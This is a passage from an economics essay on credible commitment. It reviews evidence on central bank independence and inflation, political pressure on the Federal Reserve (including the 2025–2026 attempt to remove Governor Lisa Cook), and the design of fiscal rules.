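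If people expect a devaluation, lenders ask for higher interest rates and workers ask for higher wages, and both make the existing exchange rate more painful to defend. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) gives an example in which high unemployment can bring on a crisis of this kind, because speculators know that a government already facing high unemployment will tolerate less additional pain.

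Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) suggest another way an attack could justify itself. Some governments were keeping their policies austere to qualify for Europe's planned monetary union, and a forced devaluation might disqualify them. After a successful attack, such a government would have no reason to continue with austerity. Its looser policies would then make the lower exchange rate appropriate, even if it would never have adopted them without the attack.

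It is hard to tell how much of the 1992 crisis was self-fulfilling. *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (Krugman 1996) raises the same question about models of self-fulfilling crises in general. If a recession would have forced Britain out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism within a year anyway, speculators only brought the exit forward.

Speculators were less of a threat to the gold standard's exception because it was meant for wars, which they could not start. In the ERM, a government would leave because staying hurt its economy, and speculators could cause that harm themselves. Traders who sold pounds during the Napoleonic Wars also had much more reason than traders in 1992 to worry that the pound would later return to its old value.

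### Reasons that nobody else can check

Sometimes a central bank has a good reason for higher inflation but cannot prove it. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2002) show in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* that, for a broad class of economies, the best arrangement in that case is simply a cap on inflation. Below the cap, the bank can choose any inflation rate without explaining why.

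Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 1.5 points above the bank's target. Each year the bank privately learns which inflation rate would do the least harm, and any rate from −4% to 4% is equally likely. With full discretion, inflation averages 1.5%. In this model, the best cap on inflation is 1%, which lowers average inflation to 0.5%. The average loss with this cap is 6.0, compared with 7.2 under full discretion and 7.6 if inflation must always be zero.

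The bank would like to exceed this cap in half of all years. In some of those years it would be right to, but society can't tell them from the years in which the bank is giving in to temptation, so it accepts the cap in all of them. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be. If the gap between the natural rate and the target grew to four points, the bank should have no discretion at all. The cap can still depend on events that everyone observes, so a government could raise it in wartime.

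### Four tests of an exception

These models and cases suggest four questions to ask about any escape clause, including those in budget laws and AI developers' policies.

If outsiders can't verify the trigger for an exception, Athey and colleagues' result favours a fixed limit over a clause that depends on the policymaker's explanation. Even a verifiable trigger is not enough if other people can cause it, as speculators could in 1992.

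A rule can require someone other than the party it binds to approve exceptions. In the banking panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the Bank of England needed authorization to issue more notes than the law normally allowed, and it withdrew the extra notes soon afterwards. Requiring approval is less useful if the approver always agrees. After the war with France ended in 1815, the Bank repeatedly asked to delay the return to gold, and it was allowed to do so in 1816 and again in 1818. Bordo and Kydland count these delays as discretion because the emergency was over.

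The penalty for invoking an exception should be large enough to stop the policymaker from declaring one every year, but small enough to allow one in a disaster. It must also deter breaches that people already expect, which requires a larger penalty than deterring surprise breaches. Flood and Isard thought governments might have to find the right penalty by experiment.

*How does the exception end?* In Bordo and Kydland's formal version of the gold standard, a wartime suspension lasts for the war plus a fixed delay, the same for every war. The United States had no such timetable when it began printing unbacked notes, called greenbacks, in 1862. Congress started to withdraw them in 1866, stopped in 1868, and in 1875 passed a law to restore gold payments by a majority of one. Payments resumed in 1879, almost 14 years after the Civil War ended. Investors nevertheless accepted lower interest on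 bonds that paid in greenbacks than on bonds that paid in gold, so they must have expected greenbacks to regain their value. An 1869 law guaranteeing that the government would repay its bonds in gold probably added a lot to their confidence, since it made the promise harder to break later.

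## Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

Many governments have delegated monetary policy by making their central bank *independent*, which means protecting its decisions from the government in law or in practice. In the 1980s, inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks had some of the strongest legal protection in the world. It averaged more than 12% in New Zealand, whose central bank had very little until the Act of 1989. To test whether this pattern held more widely, economists first had to quantify independence.

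### How to measure independence

In 1991, Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini scored central banks' legal independence using fifteen yes-or-no questions. Eight cover political independence, such as whether someone other than the government appoints the governor. The other seven cover economic independence, mostly whether the bank has to lend to the government. Germany scored 13, the United States and Switzerland 12, and New Zealand and Portugal 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's review *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007).

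Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) built another index in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They scored 16 features of the law in 72 countries from 0 to 1 and combined the scores using weights they considered plausible. Both indices count a legal goal of price stability as a form of independence. Debelle and Fischer objected that such a goal takes a choice away from the bank.

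The two indices can rank the same country very differently. Among 18 rich countries, Greece has the third-lowest score on the first index and the fourth-highest on the second.

Neither index measures whether anyone obeys the law. Argentina's law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, the average governor lasted about 13 months. Argentina still scored well above Britain on legal independence, and its inflation in the 1980s was over 100% a year.

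Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often governors changed. They reasoned that a central bank loses much of its independence when its governor changes more often than every four or five years, because governors then tend to leave before the government does. This measure is of little use for comparing rich countries, since none exceeded that rate. A governor may also keep the job for decades by doing what the government wants, which they suspected had happened in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain. And a government may dismiss a governor *because* inflation is high, in which case turnover is partly a result of inflation.

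They also sent a questionnaire to monetary specialists at central banks and got usable answers for 23 countries. Costa Rica's central bank ranked second for independence, behind Germany's, despite inflation above 20%. Legal scores, turnover and questionnaire answers were almost uncorrelated, except that legal scores and questionnaire answers were somewhat correlated in rich countries.

Most early studies gave each country one score for a decade or longer, so they could only compare countries with each other. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (2022) tracked legal changes in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017, using an index of 42 questions, including some about the bank's own finances and what it must publish. His *Trends in central bank independence* (2024) extends the index to 1923–2023 and counts 370 reforms. Researchers can now compare a country before and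 after a reform, but the index still measures the law, so it would miss those Argentine resignations.

### The famous correlation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen OECD countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Independence had little visible effect on growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so low inflation appeared to have no economic downside.

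Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini's scores make up half of the index that Alesina and Summers used. For the 18 countries in the Congressional Research Service's tables, the correlation between those scores and average inflation in the 1970s and 1980s is −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Each additional "yes" is associated with average inflation about one percentage point lower.

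With the index of Cukierman and colleagues, the correlation between central bank independence and inflation for the same countries and years is only −0.26. It strengthens to −0.58 without Greece and Portugal, which they classed as developing countries. The relationship is probably real, but its measured strength depends heavily on who scored the banks' independence.

The relationship between independence and inflation also depends on the period. Grilli and his co-authors found no significant relationship in the 1950s or 1960s, when most of these countries fixed their exchange rates to the dollar. A country that does this cannot have much higher inflation than the United States for long, however independent its central bank is by law.

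According to the Congressional Research Service, several studies found that limits on lending to the government explain most of the link between central bank independence and lower inflation, while rules about appointments and terms of office add little. The theory of delegation predicts instead that the governor's protection from politicians matters most. The findings suggest that independent banks had lower inflation largely because they did not have to print money to cover budget deficits. The wish to lower unemployment with surprise inflation, which drives Barro and Gordon's model, may have mattered less.

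### Does something else cause both?

Alesina and Summers drew scatter diagrams and did not control for other differences between countries. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Campillo and Miron studied 62 countries between 1973 and 1994, controlling for openness to trade, political stability, past inflation and how much the government needed inflation as a source of revenue. With these controls, independence made little difference to inflation. Openness and political stability did matter, which fits the theory of time inconsistency, although the result for independence does not.

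This result is less damaging than it first appears. In the 18 richest countries of the sample, independence still had a large and statistically significant effect. Controlling for past inflation is also questionable. If a central bank has been independent since the 1950s and its independence kept inflation low in the 1960s, adjusting for 1960s inflation removes part of the effect of independence.

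Jeffrey Fuhrer found that the link between central bank independence and lower inflation disappeared in rich countries once he controlled for other economic conditions. In some of his regressions, more independence was associated with higher inflation.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that a country gets both an independent central bank and low inflation where the financial sector opposes inflation and has political influence. In his account, inflation hurts some groups and helps others, and an independent central bank needs political allies to survive, the most important being the financial sector. He built an index of the sector's opposition to inflation, and Campillo and Miron report that it predicted both independence and low inflation. Once he controlled for the index, independence no longer predicted inflation.

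If Posen is right, a law granting independence will not lower inflation in a country that lacks a group opposed to inflation. He suggests that banks in countries with very high inflation have learned to live with it and stopped opposing it.

Financial opposition might instead work *through* independence, by giving the central bank the freedom to raise interest rates. If so, independence should still have predicted inflation in Posen's regressions, but it did not. However, if the index of independence contains more errors than the index of financial opposition, the regressions will attribute some of the effect of independence to financial opposition. This is a serious possibility, given how poorly the measures of independence agree with each other. Campillo and Miron found that financial opposition explained little of the difference in inflation between countries.

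### What happened after reforms

Comparing a country's inflation before and after a reform avoids some of these problems, because a long-standing dislike of inflation is present in both periods. Acemoglu et al. (2008) found that central bank reforms lowered inflation in countries with moderate constraints on politicians but had little or no effect where constraints were strong or weak. A likely reason is that strongly constrained politicians were already not abusing monetary policy much, while weakly constrained ones could ignore the new law.

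In countries where reform did lower inflation, government spending tended to rise. Politicians who can no longer use the central bank to please their supporters may use the budget instead.

This fits what Cukierman and colleagues found for poorer countries. Rich and developing countries had nearly the same median score for legal independence (0.33 and 0.34), but legal independence was associated with low inflation only in the rich ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. Wachtel and Blejer (2020) credit independence with improving how policy was managed in emerging markets, so reform may have been useful there even where the law alone did little to reduce inflation.

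A change in public opinion could still cause both a reform and the fall in inflation after it. Romelli partly answers this objection by finding that reforms often came when neighbouring countries had more independent central banks, or when a country was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that reforms to get a loan has not necessarily become more averse to inflation. But countries usually go to the IMF in a crisis, when inflation may be unusually high and likely to fall anyway.

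Recent findings conflict. According to Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence*, a European Central Bank blog post cites evidence from 155 central banks over 50 years that independence helps keep prices stable, though the bank has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study of 37 advanced economies that found no significant effect of independence on inflation or on the stability of growth. It found instead that the general quality of a country's institutions mattered, and that the 2022 surge in inflation depended most on how much a country imported from Russia and how this combined with its growth after the pandemic.

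The second study covers years when most advanced economies already had fairly independent central banks and low inflation. With so little variation, it could easily have missed even a substantial effect. It does suggest that independence gave countries little protection against the shock of 2022.

### The Bank of England in May 1997

On 6 May 1997, days after Labour won the British election, Chancellor Gordon Brown announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates by itself. A committee of nine would decide by majority vote. The government kept a right to override the Bank in "extreme circumstances", but was vague about what these were.

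Spiegel, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (1998), used bond prices to measure how investors reacted. The British government sells ordinary bonds, which pay fixed amounts, and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with retail prices. If an ordinary bond yields 7.5% and an index-linked one yields 3.6% on top of inflation, investors earn the same from both when inflation averages about 3.9%. The gap between the yields therefore roughly measures the average inflation investors expect until the bonds mature.

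| Bonds maturing in | Expected inflation, 2 May | Expected inflation, 6 May | Fall | Fall from 28 April to 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.60% | 3.45% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 2006 | 3.80% | 3.57% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 2016 | 3.85% | 3.51% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Markets were closed between 2 and 6 May for a holiday weekend. For the longest bonds, the fall over that weekend was about ten times the standard deviation of daily changes in the previous months. Real interest rates hardly moved.

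The table gives averages over the whole life of each bond, which hides how much expectations changed for distant years. Expected inflation fell by 0.15 points for the period up to 2001. The figures imply a fall of about 0.3 points for the next five years and 0.4 points for the decade after that. One would expect this pattern if investors thought the change in institutions would outlast the government that made it.

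The surprise matters because bond prices already reflect what investors expect. If investors had known about the announcement for months, prices would have adjusted gradually, and nobody could have separated its effect from that of other news. Much of the adjustment came at once, so slow-moving causes are unlikely to explain it. British voters and banks did not become more averse to inflation over a holiday weekend, so Posen's explanation does not work here.

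Spiegel treats his figures as a lower bound because investors had some warning. Labour's manifesto had promised to reform the Bank, although Goldman Sachs had forecast in March that Labour would consider independence only after a new advisory committee had proved itself. If investors already thought there was a 50% chance of independence on these terms, the full effect would be twice as large, about 0.7 points for the longest bonds.

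Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point that day, but forecasters had expected at least that much. The election moved expected inflation by only about 0.01 points on the first day. Spiegel could not rule out that investors were still reacting to the election result when trading resumed.

The fall can also be read less favourably. The Independent wrote at the time that the timing of the reform was a surprise but its substance was not. If independence had been certain to arrive within a year or two, bringing it forward should barely have changed expected inflation for 2006 to 2016. Either investors had doubted that it would happen, or they learned something else from the announcement. The newspaper suggested that the reform showed the new government would do what it said, so some of the fall may reflect trust in Labour more than trust in the Bank. Some may also reflect less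 uncertainty about inflation, because investors accept a lower yield on ordinary bonds when inflation worries them less.

Chadha, Macmillan and Nolan, in *Independence Day for the "Old Lady"*, put the fall in medium- and long-term interest rates at about half a point. They show that this is consistent with investors expecting a policymaker who dislikes missing the inflation target much more.

Consumer price inflation averaged 2% for the next 25 years, according to the Economics Observatory (2022), which reported this as inflation approached double figures.

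### Why wasn't disinflation cheaper?

If independence makes promises of low inflation credible, it should also let central banks reduce inflation with less unemployment. In the economy used earlier, unemployment is 5% minus any surprise inflation. Suppose the central bank announces that it will cut inflation from 6% to 2% next year, and does so. Unemployment stays at 5% if everyone believes the announcement, but rises to 9% if everyone still expects 6% inflation.

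Economists measure this cost with the *sacrifice ratio*, the output a country loses for each percentage point it cuts from inflation. Posen (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility*, studied 17 OECD countries and found no evidence that the cost was lower where central banks were independent, or that independence stopped governments from manipulating policy before elections.

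Posen considered one possible explanation, that people who trust a central bank to keep inflation steady may be more willing to sign long contracts that fix wages and prices in money. When the bank has to lower inflation, those wages and prices take longer to adjust, which makes the slump worse. But an earlier version of the paper states that the result held after he allowed for differences in contracts.

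Diana and Sidiropoulos (2004), in *Central Bank Independence, Speed of Disinflation and the Sacrifice Ratio*, found the opposite, using disinflations in 18 OECD countries between 1960 and 1990. The studies cover few countries and similar subject matter, so the answer probably depends on how each researcher dates a disinflation and estimates the lost output. OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* (2026) still argues that a bank with a good record can reduce inflation with less economic harm because financial markets believe it quickly.

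The evidence from British bonds supports that claim about markets, but bond traders can revise their expectations in an afternoon. Workers and firms set the wages and prices that determine how much unemployment rises when inflation is brought down, and they may pay little attention to a central bank's legal status, as New Zealand's experience suggests. An independent bank can still lower inflation without being believed if it is willing to cause a recession and the government cannot stop it. Rogoff's conservative banker would do this, but it would cause much more economic harm than the theory predicted.

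### How much credit does independence deserve?

Inflation also fell where central banks had been independent all along. The table uses Congressional Research Service inflation rates for 18 rich countries. It shows the average for the three whose central banks scored at least 12 on Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini's independence index, and the average for the other 15.

| | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2006 |
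|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Switzerland, United States | 2.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 15 other countries | 3.7% | 10.5% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, inflation fell by almost 4 percentage points in the three countries that already had independent central banks, so a change to independence cannot explain that fall. Oil prices, better economics and growing trade, which Romer argues reduces the temptation to inflate, are all possible causes.

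Inflation fell by about 8 points in the other 15 countries. If the common causes were at least as strong in the countries with more independent central banks, independence can account for no more than the remaining 4 points or so of their decline. Its true effect is probably smaller, because those 4 points also include the effects of healthier public finances, commitments to fixed exchange rates and any change in what voters would tolerate. Countries with very high inflation also had further to fall. Japan brought its inflation down from 9.1% in the 1970s to 2.5% in the 1980s with one of the lowest scores for legal independence in the group.

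At the other end, the British bonds point to an effect of between a third and two thirds of a percentage point in a country where inflation was already low. This is the best evidence that independence itself makes a difference, although it shows only what investors expected and comes from a single reform. Expected inflation fell most for the most distant years, so independence may do more to persuade people that low inflation will last than to bring high inflation down. Most of the fall in British inflation came before independence. Inflation averaged 12.6% in the 1970s and 3.7% in the 1990s, and the Bank of England set its own interest rates for less than three years of the 1990s.

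## What happens when a government turns against its independent central bank?

A law that makes a central bank independent is a promise by the government to leave it alone, and a later government may want to break that promise. In 1816, the US Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States. The president could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson called the bank a "hydra of corruption". Its charter was due to expire, so to end the bank he only had to block its renewal. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend the charter, and he then easily won re-election. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts this history and lists five financial panics between then and the creation of the Federal Reserve in 1913.

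The Fed's charter has no expiry date, so a president who wants to control it has to do more than refuse to renew it.

### Nixon and Burns

A president can put pressure on the people who run the central bank without changing the law. Drechsel (2026) measured this in *Political Pressure on the Fed* by going through the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama. He found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chairman. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts and Bill Clinton had six.

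A president may call the Fed chairman in a recession just to ask for advice, so contact between them is not always pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode in which the motive is well documented. In the second half of 1971, with an election a year away, Nixon met Arthur Burns 34 times and pressed him for easier monetary policy, and Burns reportedly gave in.

To estimate the effects of political pressure, Drechsel fitted a statistical model to quarterly data from 1933 to 2016, in which contacts, interest rates, prices and output can all affect each other. He defined political pressure as an unexplained change that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and required it to be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971.

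Ten additional contacts in one quarter lower interest rates by a percentage point at first and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, leaves prices about 7% higher after a decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Much as in Barro and Gordon's model, there is little sign that output rises, and unemployment does not change.

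The direction of the effect on prices is partly built into the method, because Drechsel counts a change as political pressure only if prices go up. But he did not assume how large or lasting the rise would be, or that output would fail to rise with it. Ordinary interest-rate cuts do raise output in his model. He explains the difference by noting that newspapers report the president's pressure on the Fed, so the inflation does not take people by surprise. His finding that expected inflation rises only after a fairly long delay weakens this explanation, because lower interest rates should still have stimulated the economy until then.

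The results also depend heavily on a few years. The dollar's link to gold also ended in 1971, and Handlan (2024), commenting on a draft in *Discussion*, pointed to the many other shocks of the 1970s. Drechsel checked whether other shocks explained the results by estimating a general inflation shock for 1971 without the data on contacts, and it raised prices only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode gave results similar to those from Nixon alone.

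### Trump's tweets

During his first term, Donald Trump repeatedly criticized the Fed on Twitter and demanded lower interest rates. Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2023), in *Threats to central bank independence*, compared market prices just before and after each tweet, over a window short enough that other news was unlikely to have moved prices much. After the tweets, investors lowered their forecasts of the Fed's interest rate, especially for more distant dates.

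The effect was modest. In an earlier version of the paper, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2020) put the cumulative fall at about 0.1 percentage points on average and 0.185 points at the longest horizon. The Fed usually moves its rate by 0.25 points at a time.

Investors seem to have thought that the Fed would partly give in. Long-term bond yields fell and share prices rose, so investors did not penalize the government. One draft by Bianchi and colleagues also reported a rise in the inflation rate implied by bond prices, so investors may have expected slightly more inflation as well as lower interest rates.

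### Turkey from 2018 to 2023

Turkey made its central bank independent by law in 2001. In July 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, gained the power to appoint the bank's governor by decree. He replaced four governors in just under four years.

| Governor replaced | Date | Central bank's interest rate | Latest annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
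| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | 24% | 15.7% |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 10.25% | 11.9% |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | 19% | 15.6% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | June 2023 | 8.5% | 39.6% |

Ağbal, the governor of Turkey's central bank, lost his job two days after raising its interest rate from 17% to 19%. His successor, Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate to 14% by the end of 2021 and continued cutting as inflation rose to a peak of 85.5% in October 2022.

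Energy prices rose everywhere that year after Russia invaded Ukraine. But inflation in the euro area peaked at under 11%, so energy prices can explain only a small part of Turkey's inflation. After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan let a new central bank governor reverse the policy. The interest rate reached 42.5% by December, when inflation was still about 65%.

An index based on the wording of the law could easily have missed this collapse, but the turnover of governors, which Cukierman and colleagues counted, would have shown it early.

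### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Members of the Fed's Board of Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to fire one before August 2025. On 20 August, the head of the federal housing agency published a letter accusing Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced five days later that he had fired her. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. She later called the accusation a pretext to punish her for refusing to "bow to political pressure" on interest rates, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

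A district court kept her in office, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity justified removal, and that courts could not keep her in the job while the case continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting any of these arguments would in effect let presidents fire governors at will. He reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, governors would know this and it would affect their votes. As in Lohmann's model, the threat can change decisions even if the government never carries it out.

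The Supreme Court ruled that Trump should have given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. It required a "substantial threshold" for cause but did not define it. It did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it said in a footnote that Trump may try again to remove her.

On the same day, the Court let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a 1935 precedent, as Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*. The Fed kept its protection because the majority saw it as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the four dissenters, would have struck down that protection too.

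Trump tried again in October, when he set up a "committee of inquiry", a name William Taft had used for a formal hearing that the Court mentioned in its opinion. Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser and two other officials he had chosen for government posts. Cook's lawyers said she would not appear, because the committee seemed designed to hide a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). After several delays, the committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*.

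The Justice Department had meanwhile opened a criminal investigation of the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, over cost overruns in the renovation of two Fed buildings. It dropped the investigation after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). Powell stayed on as a governor after his time as chairman ended, which kept Trump from filling his seat on the board.

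### Interest rates under a new chairman

Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, had called for lower interest rates while seeking the job. He took over on 22 May 2026. Inflation reached 4.2% that month, its highest in three years, largely because the war with Iran had made fuel more expensive. By July, Warsh was saying that anyone who thought the Fed would accept inflation above 2% would be disappointed, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026).

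In September the Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to 3.75–4.00%, its first increase since 2023. Mint saw the decision as an affirmation of the Fed's independence and reported that Trump blamed the "very tough board" but not Warsh.

On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the Fed left the rate unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, dissented because they wanted another increase. According to Business Today, Warsh said that most of his colleagues did not think the economy was overheating, and that higher rates were already restraining borrowing.

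Inflation figures published after the meeting showed that, on the Fed's preferred measure, prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, or 3.3% higher without food and energy (The National, *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening*, 2026). The yield on ten-year government bonds rose back above 5% (*Fed-Zinserhöhung am 9. Dezember*, 2026). By 4 December, investors considered a quarter-point rate increase at the meeting of 8–9 December almost certain, although a call between Trump and Warsh had added some political uncertainty (Once, *Fed rate hike all but certain*, 2026).

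### Did the Fed give way?

It would be hard to describe the central bank as captured. Trump wanted lower interest rates and chose a chairman who had argued for them, but rates went up. The governor he was trying to fire voted to raise them further.

The Fed may still have done less than it would have done without the pressure. One rough check is the Taylor rule, the formula that Orphanides applied to the 1970s. With inflation at 3.3% and the economy at full capacity, it gives

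2 + 3.3 + ½ × (3.3 − 2) = 5.95%

The actual interest rate was about two percentage points below the formula's rate. Part of that gap may come from the formula's assumption that the normal real interest rate is 2%. If the normal rate has fallen to 1%, the gap is only about one point.

Some of the doubts about the Fed's resolve came from its own officials. Cook warned that it risked acting too late, and Hammack worried that an "inflationary mindset" could take hold. Governor Christopher Waller said he would be open to a half-point increase. According to El Cronista's *Kevin Warsh y el fantasma de 2018* (2026), the minutes of the October meeting show that "almost all" participants expected further increases, which raises the question of why they waited until after the election.

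However, a committee trying to help the president's party would probably not have raised rates in September, with the same election approaching. The worst inflation figures were also not yet available in October. The pause looks the same whether officials were cautious or afraid, and the Fed's decisions in the 1970s are hard to interpret for the same reason.

The inflation is weak evidence of political pressure. Oil reached $120 a barrel during the war, and food and energy directly account for about half a point of the 1.8 points by which inflation exceeded the target in October. The remaining 1.3 points also have causes outside the Fed, because firms pass on fuel costs, tariffs raise import prices, and building AI data centres has pushed up electricity prices. Inflation had been above target for more than five years, so the problem began well before Trump tried to fire Cook.

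Expected inflation would be a better guide. If people thought politicians were taking over the Fed, they should expect more inflation many years from now, the reverse of what happened in Britain in 1997. Warsh said in July that expected inflation had fallen over the previous month, both in surveys and in bond prices. But the period was short and fuel prices were also falling, so this is only weak evidence that people trusted the Fed. High bond yields are also ambiguous, because they can reflect expected inflation, heavy government borrowing or a belief that the Fed will keep raising rates.

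Drechsel's estimate cannot be applied directly to this episode because he measured private contacts with a chairman who gave in, whereas Trump used public attacks and legal threats against officials who mostly did not give in. If pressure is inflationary because it is public, such attacks could raise expected inflation even without lowering interest rates.

### What protected the Fed

The Fed's governors serve long terms that end in different years, so a president gets to fill few seats. Cook's term runs until 2038. Powell's runs until January 2028 and is the only governor's term due to expire before Trump leaves office.

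Replacing the Fed's chairman changes only one of the twelve votes on interest rates, and the heads of regional banks hold some of the others. In June, nearly half of the Fed's 19 policymakers favoured higher rates that year, and only one expected a cut. A committee gives less protection if one person can replace its members, as in Turkey, where Erdoğan dismissed three members of the rate-setting committee by decree in October 2021.

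The courts kept Cook in office for more than 15 months after Trump announced that he had fired her, and she voted throughout. Even if she eventually loses her case, the delay matters, because by Persson and Tabellini's reasoning a delay only has to outlast existing wage contracts.

The Senate has to confirm new governors and chairmen, which gave a single Republican senator enough leverage to help end the investigation of Powell. Democrats won control of the Senate in November, so if Trump fired Cook, he would now need them to agree to her replacement.

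Bond investors can also make political pressure backfire. If they expect a compliant Fed to allow more inflation, they demand higher long-term interest rates, which makes mortgages more expensive even as the Fed cuts its own rate. This protection is probably the least reliable, because long-term yields fell after Trump's tweets in his first term.

None of these protections would stop Congress from changing the law. Roberts wrote that any change to the Fed's legal protection must come from Congress, and majorities in both houses could repeal it with the president's signature. McCallum's objection that delegation only moves the problem to the government therefore still applies. So far, a president has tried to control the Fed without changing the law, and Congress has not tried to change it to help him.

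## Do fiscal rules bind the governments that adopt them?

Many governments have given independent central banks control of interest rates but kept control of taxes, spending and borrowing. To make their budget promises more believable, they often adopt a *fiscal rule*, a standing numerical limit on the deficit, the debt or spending.

Taxes can be time-inconsistent even if a government never borrows. As with the taxes on savings described earlier, a government would like to promise low taxes on factories and then raise them once people have built the factories. Stanley Fischer built a simple model of this problem in 1980, and Chari later adapted it.

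Suppose each household has $60,000, which it can spend now or put into a factory that will be worth $72,000 next year. The government will need $21,000 per household next year. Without a wage tax, each household would earn $100,000, and each percentage point of wage tax lowers its earnings by $1,000. The last column shows a household's consumption minus the cost of its effort. That cost is earnings²/200, with both measured in thousands of dollars.

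| What happens | Factory tax | Wage tax | Earnings | Result per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a promise of low factory taxes | $12,000 | 10% | $90,000 | $100,500 |
| Government breaks the promise after people invest | $21,000 | 0% | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| People expect this and build nothing | 0 | 30% | $70,000 | $84,500 |

A factory tax of $12,000 leaves investors with the $60,000 they started with, which is just enough to make them invest. Once they have invested, the government can make every household $500 better off by taxing only factories. But households that expect this don't invest, because they would get back only $51,000, and the government then has to raise all its revenue from wages. Each household ends up $16,000 worse off than if the government had been able to commit.

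Reputation should work well here because the government would gain little by cheating. If people refused to invest for one year after a broken promise, a government would keep its word even if it gave next year a weight of only 0.04. Chari also shows that a delay can replace commitment in this model. If tax changes take effect a year later, the government sets each tax before people decide whether to invest, so it has a reason to keep the tax low. Delay helps less if factories last for many years.

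In *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* (1980), Kydland and Prescott repeated their advice to keep tax rates roughly constant and added that the budget should balance on average. They argued that the best tax plan would almost certainly be time-inconsistent and might be too complicated to explain to the public.

### Debt and the next election

Borrowing lets a government pay for a war without raising taxes so much that people work less when the country needs them most. After the war, the government could cut taxes by refusing to repay. If lenders expect this, they won't lend, and the government has to balance its budget every year. Stable democracies rarely default openly, but surprise inflation has a similar effect.

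In 1983, Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey studied this problem in a model economy without factories or other capital. They found that a government certain to honour its debts can make its tax plan time-consistent by carefully choosing when those debts fall due. This doesn't work if the government can reduce what it owes through inflation.

The best plan may include some defaults. Chari describes a country at war that has an even chance of peace next year. The government does best to repay its debt only if peace comes, because otherwise it would have to raise taxes while still paying for the war. Ignoring interest, a bond that promises $100 on these terms sells for $50. If the war continues and the government doesn't pay, lenders will lend again because the price already reflected that risk. An adviser who sees that earlier defaults did no harm might recommend defaulting in peacetime, after which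 nobody would lend.

Governments also tend to borrow too much because they may lose the next election. The party in power chooses how to spend the money, but its opponents may have to repay the debt. If it therefore counts only $60 of every $100 the country will have to repay, it will borrow $100 for a project worth $70. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, note that this bias can also arise without elections, when a government combines the wishes of citizens who differ in how patient they are.

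This *deficit bias* is more like the problem of Strotz's spender than the flood-plain problem, because the government's goals differ from those of the society that wrote the rule. A borrowing limit can help reduce the bias, but it does little to protect factory owners.

### Who enforces the rules

The main kinds of fiscal rule limit the deficit, the debt, spending or tax revenue. A government controls its spending more directly than its deficit, which grows in a recession as tax receipts fall. In a survey of the evidence, *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, Potrafke (2023) judges limits on deficits and spending to be more effective than limits on revenue.

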